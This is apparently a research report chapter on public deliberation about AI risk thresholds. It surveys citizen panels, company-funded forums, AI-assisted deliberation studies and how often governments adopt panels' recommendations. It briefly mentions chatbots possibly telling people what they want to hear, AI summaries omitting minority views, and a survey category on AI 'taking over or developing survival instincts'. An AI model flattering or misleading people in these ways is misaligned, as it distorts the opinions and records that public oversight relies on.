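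Micah Weinberg writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that AI summaries may also leave out minority opinions and overstate agreement. In his example, 200 of 10,000 people commenting on a transport plan raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary either merges those concerns into a general category or omits them. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. He also says that no international body certifies AI tools for public deliberation, although election monitors have norms for voting technology.

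The best-known experiment, reported by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, was more favourable to AI. It tested the Habermas Machine, a system that reads participants' written opinions and drafts a statement they might all accept. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. The successful statements also took account of dissenting opinions. DemocracyNext objects that participants never talk to each other, so the process hardly counts as deliberation. For a panel on thresholds, a popular statement may also be too vague to use. For example, "Companies need strong safeguards for dangerous models" could satisfy both members who would allow release with precautions and members who would never allow it.

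A commissioner also has to consider who made any AI the panel uses. If a panel on Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds used that company's model to summarise its discussion, the company would have some influence over the record even if its staff never edited it. A competitor's model might not help much, because all AI companies have an interest in how strict thresholds are, and earlier research has found that the political biases of different models are highly correlated.

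### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites that research and proposes a way to judge whether an AI system has a healthy influence on people's opinions. It compares how opinions change after a conversation with a model to how they change in deliberative polls on the same questions. This method assumes that a deliberative poll is a legitimate way to change someone's mind, but it doesn't require deciding which opinions are right.

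Researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on a total of 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. Three quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six AI models, while the control group talked to a model about travel. Afterwards everyone gave their opinions again. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their minds. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 on American politics and 1.30 on AI policy, though some of that is the ordinary variation in how people answer a question twice.

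Across proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the original polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so talking to a chatbot was not enough to produce it. But the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The gap between them shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls, while it grew by a statistically insignificant 0.03 after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

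The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is reassuring if the shared influence is good. If it isn't, panel members who compared two models' answers might wrongly take their agreement as a sign of neutrality. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The standard can only be as good as the polls behind it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into a briefing and that no choice is free of bias. A model could score well by repeating a poll's mistakes. About half of the proposals came from Meta's forum, so on AI policy, the standard for healthy influence comes from an exercise that an AI company commissioned. Kroner Dale and colleagues, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, add that a model could move people in the right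 direction with faulty arguments, and that a different random sample might have changed its mind differently. They treat it as a warning when a model moves people in the opposite direction from a poll, but they say companies should not train models to match the polls. If companies did, an AI assistant could push each new panel towards the conclusions of earlier ones.

### What organisers can do about it

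The usual safeguard is to have people with opposing interests approve the briefing. For a panel on AI thresholds, they might include a company's safety staff, an academic who thinks the danger is exaggerated, someone who wants development to stop and a medical researcher who stands to benefit from better models. Each has a reason to catch errors that favour the others. But they may agree on bland wording, or leave out something none of them cares about. The board in Scotland included no testimony from people who lived near wind farms, and at least half of the witnesses later thought this would have helped. If the members cannot agree, they could print both versions so that the panel sees the dispute.

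Members can also choose some of the witnesses. This weakens the organisers' control, but at the start members may not know what to ask or may choose people they already agree with. In a set of juries on nuclear power, the organisers dealt with this by choosing the first day's witnesses and letting members pick the rest from a list. A panel on AI could do the same, with enough time between meetings to recruit busy specialists. It could also pay witnesses who have no employer to cover their time. None of the ten projects the Scottish researchers compared did so, and one witness complained that industry speakers could produce slicker presentations than voluntary groups. But five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment inappropriate or unnecessary, and one said it would compromise a witness's position.

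Neither safeguard measures how much the briefing steered the panel. A commissioner could test this by running two panels with different briefings, one written by people most worried about missing a danger and the other by people more worried about losing useful models. If both panels chose a similar risk tolerance, the choice of briefing probably didn't matter much, and if they differed, the commissioner would know how far to trust either result.

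Measuring how far experts and briefing material steer a panel would require large panels. If about half of each panel supports a stricter limit, two deliberative polls of 226 people could differ by about 9 percentage points through chance alone, and two juries of 34 by about 24 points. The actual margins would be wider because members of a group influence each other. Comparing two juries could therefore detect only a very large effect, although the reasons they give might still be informative.

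A cheaper version would use one large panel and give half of each small group one briefing and half the other. Members would answer a private questionnaire after reading, then exchange briefings, discuss them and answer again. The first questionnaire would show how much the choice of briefing affected answers, and the second would show whether discussion had removed the difference, as it did in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups. Weinberg warns that people who receive different material may struggle to find common ground, which is a good reason to let everyone read both briefings before the discussion. The comparison would still miss any slant the two briefings shared, such as leaving out the same danger.

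## What have public deliberations on AI asked and found?

Organisers of public deliberations on AI have mostly asked where people want AI in their lives, how chatbots should behave and which dangers matter most. Participants tend to favour human control and outside checks on companies. In December 2026, four searches of the web, research papers and news found no lay panel asked to choose a capability threshold or a numerical limit on risk. The searches may have missed exercises that were unpublished or covered only by the local press.

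| Type of question | Example | Who has asked lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and rights | Should AI help decide who gets parole? | Researchers in Norway, Stanford on Colorado's law, panels in Belgium and Switzerland, the Global Dialogues |
| Model behaviour | Should a chatbot seem human? | Meta, the Industry-Wide Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Risk priorities | Which dangers matter most? | The Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI |
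| Acceptable level of risk | How likely may a disaster be? | No panel found |
| Dangerous capabilities | Which ability should stop a release? | No panel found |

In some of these exercises people answered questions alone online and did not deliberate.

### Where people want AI

The best experiment on government uses of AI is a Norwegian deliberative poll by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, which covered three tasks: relocating refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. According to a summary posted by CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy, participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions overall once they knew more about them. Earlier studies had found that better-informed people tend to be more supportive, but education or an interest in technology could have explained both. The Norwegian poll had a control group, so it is better evidence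 that learning itself raised support.

The result weakens the assumption that lay people always become more cautious as they hear more about AI. It may not apply to frontier AI, though, because participants learned about particular services with obvious benefits. A panel on biological weapons would hear a lot about how a model could help someone kill people.

People are much less willing to let AI decide alone. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, runs a series of online consultations called the Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the ninth round, the organisation asked 1,103 people in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should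 never decide the rules everyone lives under.

These respondents can't have been objecting only to mistakes, because the question's premise was that AI would make fewer. They wanted a red line, and no risk threshold, however strict, would satisfy them. A panel on AI might similarly object to some abilities whatever their risk, and its organisers would need to let members say so.

When the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 67% were under 35. It warns that the results are not a nationally representative poll.

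In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use predictive systems.

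The poll was better suited to measuring national opinion than opinion in Colorado. The margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points for a sample of 52, compared with about 7 for a sample of 202. Comparing the Coloradans' final answers with those of their control group could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The Act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, so the poll's subject differed from the models to which capability thresholds apply.

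Colorado rewrote the Act the following year. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis set up a working group in the same month as the poll. The group met in private, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil-rights and labour groups on the other, and eventually agreed unanimously on a new framework.

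The new law, SB 26-189, drops the requirements for companies that use these systems to have a detailed risk management policy and complete a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It also replaces a specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with the state's existing discrimination laws. The poll had covered these companies' legal responsibilities, but Stanford had organised it, so the state had not committed to responding.

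Some panels have considered much broader questions. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI, made up of 11 members of the British public, followed events around the country's AI Safety Summit and called for citizens to have a place in AI governance. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing AI in the European Union. The AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, surveyed people in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 and then held a four-day citizens' assembly, which wrote proposals for political authorities. Broad questions let members raise whatever matters to them, but few groups with four days to cover all of AI would use that time to decide what probability of a biological attack is acceptable.

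### How people want models to behave

Meta has paid for some of the largest deliberations on AI. Its 2023 Community Forum on chatbots involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants considered whether chatbots should be human-like, whether they should use a person's past conversations or online activity, and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships.

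According to the final report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024), participants met in small video groups and received arguments for and against each proposal. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not volunteered to speak and intervened if anyone was uncivil. A control group of 1,108 people did not deliberate. Participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it, and the opinions of people who used AI moved closer to those of people who didn't.

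A panel on thresholds would also mix daily users of AI with people who have never tried it, so it is encouraging that discussion can bring their views closer together, though this doesn't show which group had the better view to start with. In her overview of the forums, Siu says people are generally open to different uses of chatbots if companies keep them properly informed. This is useful advice for a product team, but telling users about a model's dangers does little for the victims of someone who misuses it.

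Meta followed the exercise with more forums. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a 2024 forum on generative AI with more than 1,000 participants. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* covers another, on devices such as smart glasses, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. Landemore thinks the forums proved that large-scale deliberation can work, but wants Meta to replace occasional pilots with a permanent institution.

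The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 asked a question more like the one behind a capability threshold, which ties precautions to an AI's abilities. The forum involved six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) and 503 people in the United States and India, who discussed AI agents that can plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before completing an action.

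Answers like these could show how much risk people will tolerate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and that users who have to approve each payment catch nine out of ten mistakes. Someone who would use the agent with approval but not without it accepts one wrong payment in 10,000 and rejects one in 1,000, so their limit is somewhere in between. Stanford's announcement gives no error rates, so nobody can work out such a limit from its findings.

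The approval safeguard would also fail against the main dangers that capability thresholds address. It protects users from an agent's mistakes, but a user who wanted to make a weapon would approve every step. People who think of themselves as the user may overlook this, so a panel on thresholds would need to consider risks to other people too.

Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the forum's results. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results highlighted the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Neither executive announced product changes. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

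Anthropic went further in 2023, when it trained a model on the public's answers. For this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But Anthropic did not adopt the method as its normal practice. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public.

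In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews left out people who don't use Claude, though they could also be harmed by its misuse.

Companies can train a model on principles about behaviour and test the result, but someone would have to turn a risk tolerance of 1 in 10,000 into a capability threshold before companies could apply it. This may be one reason companies have asked the public much more about how models should behave than about how much risk from them is acceptable.

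Also in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of consulting the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes one of the projects, which used GPT-4 to help organise large online dialogues. The project also used "bridging-based ranking", which favours proposals with support from groups that usually disagree.

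Suppose 900 people are enthusiastic about AI and 100 are worried about it. One proposal has the support of 80% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the worried, or 73% of everyone. Another has the support of 65% and 60%, or 64.5% of everyone. The first proposal wins a simple vote, while the second wins if proposals are ranked by their lowest support in either group. Ranking them this way could help a panel find a limit that both groups could accept, but it also gives a small minority a lot of influence over everyone else's access to AI, so choosing the counting rule is also a value judgment.

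Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI consulted the public again in 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Its capability thresholds are in a different document, the Preparedness Framework.

### Which dangers people put first

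The exercise that came closest to addressing dangerous capabilities took place over two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project organised it, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. According to the organisation's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public. They chose between two statements at a time on a website and could add their own.

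After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 136 statements remained, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". It scored 67 out of 100, meaning it won roughly two thirds of its match-ups. The lowest-ranked was that we should get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

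The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by their average scores. The top six were:

| Rank | Category | Number of statements | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Human control and monitoring of AI |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Whether people understand AI and the reasons for its answers |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Regulation, transparency and company accountability |
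| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons and disinformation |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Accuracy and reliability |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | AI systems taking over or developing survival instincts |

The organisers wanted to know which risks researchers should develop tests for, but participants' highest priorities were who controls AI and whether people understand it. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, and extended its recommendations beyond tests to measures such as monitoring models after release and sharing data on how people use them.

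That conclusion is plausible, but the method exaggerates what we can learn from the categories. General statements have an advantage because almost anyone can support sensible oversight, while people disagree about whether hate speech or job losses are the bigger problem. A single statement also affects a small category's average more than a large one's. If four statements about understanding had averaged 55, adding the top statement would have raised the category's average by 2.4 points. Adding it to 31 governance statements with the same average would have raised theirs by only 0.4.

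The fourth place for misuse is very weak evidence of how participants viewed biological weapons, because the category also included scams, hate speech and false information. Participants who ranked it highly may have been thinking mainly of disinformation. Like the polls on the pace of AI, the ranking doesn't measure how much risk people would accept.

People who wanted a red line had trouble expressing it because the moderators removed statements that the organisers could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This rule made sense for an exercise about tests for existing models, but in one about thresholds it would have removed the strictest possible answer before anyone could vote on it.

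Most participants never discussed their answers with anyone. Six later spoke with OpenAI at a roundtable, after volunteering and having a short conversation with the organisers. One of them worried that people who relied on AI would lose the ability to think critically, much as she thought GPS had weakened their sense of direction. Another feared that governments might depend on AI for so many decisions that people would lose control over their lives. These comments helped explain what participants meant by overreliance, which a ranking could not do, but six volunteers can't represent the other 994.

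In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. It mostly pointed to work already under way, such as its network of outside testers, and did not promise to change any particular test or limit. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, but had no category for overreliance, the public's top concern. A company could reasonably limit such a framework to catastrophes and address overreliance elsewhere, but that is a decision about which harms count, and the participants were never asked to make it.

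Governments have also consulted larger numbers of people online. More than 11,000 people took part in a consultation before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation, began the same year, and its first topic was recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. These exercises work well for collecting suggestions from many people, but setting a capability threshold requires more explanation than most online participants are likely to sit through.

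### Who has been asked about limits

The most relevant public consultation was the one Schuett and colleagues ran on the OECD's AI website. They asked about the value of different types of threshold, how governments and companies could set them, and what should happen when a model exceeds one. Participants did not have to say how much risk was acceptable. Thirteen of the 45 discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Eleven focused on how autonomous AI systems are, and three treated self-replication as a red line.

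MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said. They judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Setting a risk threshold also requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A lay panel could say what probability it would tolerate in each of the 24 areas, and a regulator could then compare its answers with the experts' estimates.

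Policy professionals have led the work on red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in Athens that followed a campaign for AI red lines at the United Nations and an expert workshop on AI incidents. In spring 2026, 99 stakeholders met in Edinburgh for a one-day assembly on AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. They were not a lay panel, but the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a citizens' assembly as an important next step.

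There has been no panel on limits, although the case book in Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* includes participatory exercises on AI from every continent. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, which supports assemblies, argues that they are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. If so, organisers have mostly passed over the question on which lay people have the strongest claim to be heard.

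There are several likely reasons. Companies have paid for many of the largest exercises, and they have little incentive to ask whether they should withhold a model. To ask about risk, organisers must also agree on credible estimates, which experts have struggled to provide. A commissioner who asks for a number may also get one that is very expensive to follow. The Australian survey on delaying advanced AI shows that researchers can at least put the trade-off to ordinary people, although its respondents did not deliberate.

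### What a regulator could take from the answers

A regulator could be fairly confident that the public wants outside checks on AI. In July 2025, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found large majorities in both parties in favour of several kinds of regulation. The programme's surveys give people a short briefing and arguments from both sides before they answer. Letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems it finds had 78% support, compared with 77% in 2024, with 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats in favour. Requiring companies to tell the government, if it asked, how they had trained decision-making AI had 74% support, compared with 72% the year before.

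These preferences have lasted through at least a year of rapid progress in AI, and they match results from quite different methods. The Americans who ranked statements in 2023 also put oversight first, and participants in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted users to keep control of what AI agents do. A regulator could use this evidence to justify outside audits, or to resist a company that wants to judge its own compliance in private.

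The 78% support for the audit proposal does not show where its supporters would set a capability threshold. Companies would have to fix the problems that auditors found, but someone has to decide what counts as a problem. A person who thinks a model should never help a novice with any stage of making a weapon can support the proposal, and so can a person who would allow help with all but the last stage.

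The deliberations could help a regulator decide who should test AI models and whether to publish the results. None would help it decide which models to allow in the earlier worked example, where one model doubles a novice's chance of success at two stages of an attack and the other doubles it at three. To decide whether to allow both, only the first, or neither, the regulator would have to ask people a question that included the number of expected attacks, the added risk and what they would lose if the company withheld the model.

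## How often do panel recommendations become binding rules?

Nobody has a good figure for how often panels' recommendations become binding rules. Most studies count any recommendation an authority has carried out, from repaving a road to changing a law. By that measure, governments often carry out much of what their commissioned panels recommend. Proposals that cost a lot or conflict with existing policy are carried out much less often, and a strict capability threshold could do both. Even a government that promises to follow a panel usually keeps the legal power to reject its recommendations.

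### What the counts show

The OECD's 2020 study covered 289 processes but had data on implementation for only 55. Public authorities carried out every recommendation in 36% of those 55 cases, more than half of them in another 40%, and none in 11%. Authorities that follow their panels have more reason to publicise it, so the 55 cases may be unusually successful. If authorities carried out half or fewer of the recommendations in all the other 234 cases, the share of panels that got most of what they recommended would fall from 76% to about 15%.

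The study also left out many panels that were unlikely to have much effect. Chwalisz explains in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* that a panel was included only if decision-makers had agreed in advance to respond to its recommendations or act on them. Most of the large deliberations on AI would not qualify, because companies, universities or non-profits organised them.

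According to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, the number of institutionalised processes, which recur under a law or established practice, rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023. Most are local or regional. The increase suggests that governments find panels useful, but it does not show that they adopt more of the panels' recommendations.

The most detailed evidence on individual proposals comes from Spain. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed proposals from 39 participatory processes that local governments in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. The researchers read official documents, conducted 162 interviews and compared different people's accounts. They reliably established the outcome of 555 proposals. Local governments fully implemented 36%, changed or partly implemented 32%, and rejected or never acted on the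 other 32%. The researchers counted a proposal as rejected if officials accepted it but then did nothing.

These processes were mostly advisory councils, planning exercises and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money. They are weak evidence of how often lay panels succeed, but better evidence of which proposals get implemented. The table gives the chance of full implementation that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

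| Feature of the proposal or process | Chance if present | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| High cost | 24% | 49% |
| Outside funding | 49% | 31% |
| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 24% |
| Part of a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

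The size and wealth of the town made no significant difference, and neither did its experience with public participation.

In the same model, a proposal that conflicts with existing policy has about 0.41 times the odds of a better outcome, and an expensive proposal has about 0.23 times the odds of one that costs nothing. The effects multiply, so a proposal with both problems has about 0.09 times the odds of one with neither. If a free proposal that didn't conflict with existing policy had a 60% chance of full implementation, an expensive one that did would have about a 12% chance.

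AI companies would bear most of the cost of a capability threshold, not the government that adopted it, so the Spanish result for cost may not apply. However, the companies could lobby against the threshold, which would reduce its support among politicians. The result for support also needs some caution because the researchers asked about it years later, when officials may have remembered being keener than they were on the proposals that went ahead.

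### Why adoption rates mislead

A high adoption rate may mean only that a panel recommended what the government was going to do anyway. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations, six of which the government had already planned. If the government carries out those six and one other, it has adopted 70% of the recommendations, but the panel persuaded it to do only one new thing. Font and colleagues think that many of the successful Spanish proposals would probably have gone ahead without any public participation.

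Vague recommendations also raise the adoption rate, because a government could do almost anything about AI and say it had followed a panel that asked for "strong safeguards". That claim would be harder to make if the panel had asked for the added risk to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A panel that wants to know whether its advice was followed should therefore make specific recommendations, even though they are easier to reject.

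Most counts give every recommendation the same weight, so an AI company could accept nine recommendations about publishing test results, reject a tenth about when to stop training, and report that it had adopted 90%. The percentages can also be unreliable. One account of a 2014 panel on Melbourne's ten-year budget reports that the council accepted 10 of the panel's 11 recommendations (91%), but also that it accepted 95% of the panel's proposals.

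Much of the evidence comes from the authorities themselves. Font and colleagues relied partly on municipal staff to tell them what had happened, and they could not study processes so badly organised that they left no record. They warn that both problems may have made their rates too high.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology was set up to inform parliament and the public, and parliament never promised to follow its lay panels. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, cites a European study in which 75% of members of parliament knew about the consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew about them, or about one in ten of all members, thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or to initiatives such as laws.

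Timing was part of the problem, since some reports reached parliament years before it considered the issue and others a few months after it had decided. Members also seldom attended meetings about the results. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that public participation should help representative institutions assess technology, not replace their assessment. He thought participation was more likely to be effective where civil society was strong and articulate.

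Some conferences did precede changes in policy. After the first one, on gene technology in 1987, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a biotechnology research programme. Another panel said employers should never require blood tests from job applicants. Parliament discussed the issue, and in 1992 Denmark banned the requirement, partly because of the conference, according to Heierbacher.

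The best-known example is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects in food. A lay panel considered it in May 1989, in cooperation with the Danish parliament's research committee. Parliament then decided against irradiating food, except for dry spices, and Denmark kept that policy for years.

It is less clear that the panel changed anything. A minister's list in the UK Parliament's *Food irradiation*, from June 1989, shows that Denmark allowed irradiation only of spices and herbs. If Denmark had approved this before the panel met, parliament was keeping its existing rule. The panel may still have made the rule harder to loosen later, but a count of policy changes would miss that effect.

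The Board organised more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved it as a public body. A private foundation took over its work, according to Participedia. A panel on AI thresholds would be just as vulnerable if its budget depended on a government's goodwill.

### South Korea, South Australia and France

South Korea's 2017 panel on nuclear power is a rare case in which a government promised in advance to follow the result. Moon Jae-in had campaigned for president on a promise to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were more than a quarter complete when he took office. His government suspended construction and set up a committee under a former Supreme Court judge. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them for the panel, balancing the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors.

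In the first survey, about 37% wanted construction to resume, 28% wanted to cancel it, and the rest were undecided. The 471 people who finished the process studied the issue for about a month and then met for three days. At the end, 59.5% voted to resume construction, and 53% favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run.

The cabinet adopted both recommendations within days, though no law required it to, and construction resumed. The committee had stressed during the summer that its role was only advisory and that the government would decide. The result went against Moon's campaign promise, but it also gave him a respectable reason to abandon an expensive commitment. The more general recommendation did not last, because his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out of nuclear power after taking office in 2022.

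In 2016, a royal commission in South Australia estimated that the state could make more than A$100 billion by storing other countries' nuclear waste. The premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested, and his government asked a jury of about 350 people under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea. After six days of meetings, two thirds of the jurors said the state should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented.

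Weatherill responded to the verdict by proposing a statewide referendum, with a veto for the Aboriginal community at any site. But the opposition party withdrew its support for the project within days of the jury's report, and Weatherill gave up the plan in 2017. The jury had no legal power, and other opponents had also campaigned against the plan, so the jury's influence on the outcome is uncertain. It probably made it much harder for the opposition to keep supporting an unpopular project.

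France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had a much broader task. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens worked on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, while respecting social justice. Legal experts helped them draft proposals that could go straight to lawmakers. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly to the regulatory process.

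The convention made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. The government later said it was carrying out about 100, or roughly two thirds, in full or in part. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only 10% as adopted in full, 37% as weakened and 53% as rejected. Reporterre's total is only 47% even if the weakened proposals count as adopted, so the two sides must have disagreed about more than partial adoption, for example about measures the government had only announced.

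Numerical proposals are easier to check. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. It wanted an extra tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, but the government chose 1,800 kg. In both cases the government accepted the type of limit but loosened it. A government could do the same with a panel's AI threshold, for example by accepting a limit on help with biological weapons but setting it several times higher than the panel proposed. When the convention's members met again in 2021, they rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

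### What separates high from low uptake

The Korean panel had to answer one question, and the government could carry out either answer almost immediately. The French convention produced a long list, and many of its proposals needed a vote in parliament or imposed costs on industries that could oppose them. A long list also lets a government adopt the easy items and still claim success. Font and colleagues expected local governments to implement a smaller share of proposals when a process produced more of them. Their data showed this pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

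Promises help, but their wording matters. The Korean government promised to follow the answer to a question it had written, so everyone could tell whether it kept its word. Macron promised to pass on proposals he had not seen, and the phrase "without filter" left room to argue about what he had committed to do. An AI company or regulator could make a credible promise by stating in advance the range of risk tolerances it would adopt and the reasons it would accept for departing from the panel's choice.

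What happens if nobody acts may be just as important. The waste store in South Australia needed new laws, a site and public money, so the jury's opposition prevailed once the parties lost interest. But if a panel recommends a stricter AI threshold and nobody acts on it, the company keeps its own threshold and releases the model. South Korea avoided this problem by stopping construction while the panel deliberated. A regulator could similarly apply a stricter temporary threshold until it has answered the panel, although companies would have good reason to object if the answer took years.

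The interests of those in power matter in every case. In Spain, support from politicians and civil servants was the strongest predictor of whether a proposal went ahead. Moon may have been relieved to lose the vote on Shin-Kori. The Irish government wanted a way to deal with abortion, a question it had long avoided. Most politicians have no comparable reason to want a stricter limit on AI, unless an accident or an angry public gives them one. But there are too few national cases to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

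### Why should people who were not selected accept the result?

A high rate of uptake is desirable only if a panel has some right to influence everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who were not selected have no good reason to defer to the panel's conclusion. They did not choose its members, cannot remove them and did not take part in the discussion that changed the members' minds. If the panel's recommendation became law anyway, they would have to obey a decision they had no part in making, which Lafont calls "blind deference".

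Organisers of deliberative polls would reply that the panel's conclusion is what the whole public would think after studying the issue. Lafont objects that members start with the same knowledge and opinions as other citizens, but as deliberation informs them, they stop sharing the opinions of the people they are supposed to represent.

Even if the whole public would have split the same way as the panel, a citizen who did not take part could not tell from the result which side they would have joined. In Korea, 40.5% of participants voted to cancel the reactors after hearing all the evidence. A Korean who knew they cared much more about nuclear accidents than most people do had some reason to think they would have been in that minority.

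Landemore defends a larger role for panels in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that most people in any large democracy have to defer to a few, since hardly anyone follows the debates behind the laws elected politicians pass. Random selection gives everyone an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour people with money, connections and confidence. Citizens can also authorise a panel collectively, for example by voting to create it. They need not defer to it blindly if its work is public and they can challenge the result in a referendum.

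Lafont can answer that voters can punish a politician at the next election but have no such power over panel members. This difference is real, but it matters less for a technical limit that hardly any voters know about. Landemore's argument also works best for a permanent institution that the public has approved, and few existing panels are like that. A one-off panel set up by a regulator or company has a weaker claim to bind anyone.

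Lafont thinks lay panels can usefully alert the public to neglected issues, challenge politicians' decisions and show where public opinion might go after more debate. On AI, a panel could publish a risk tolerance much stricter than the one implied by a company's threshold, and campaigners could use the gap to pressure the legislature. Her objection also applies to limits that a company's board chooses for everyone else, and it implies that elected legislatures should set those limits, with panels advising them.

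### The Democracy Levels scale

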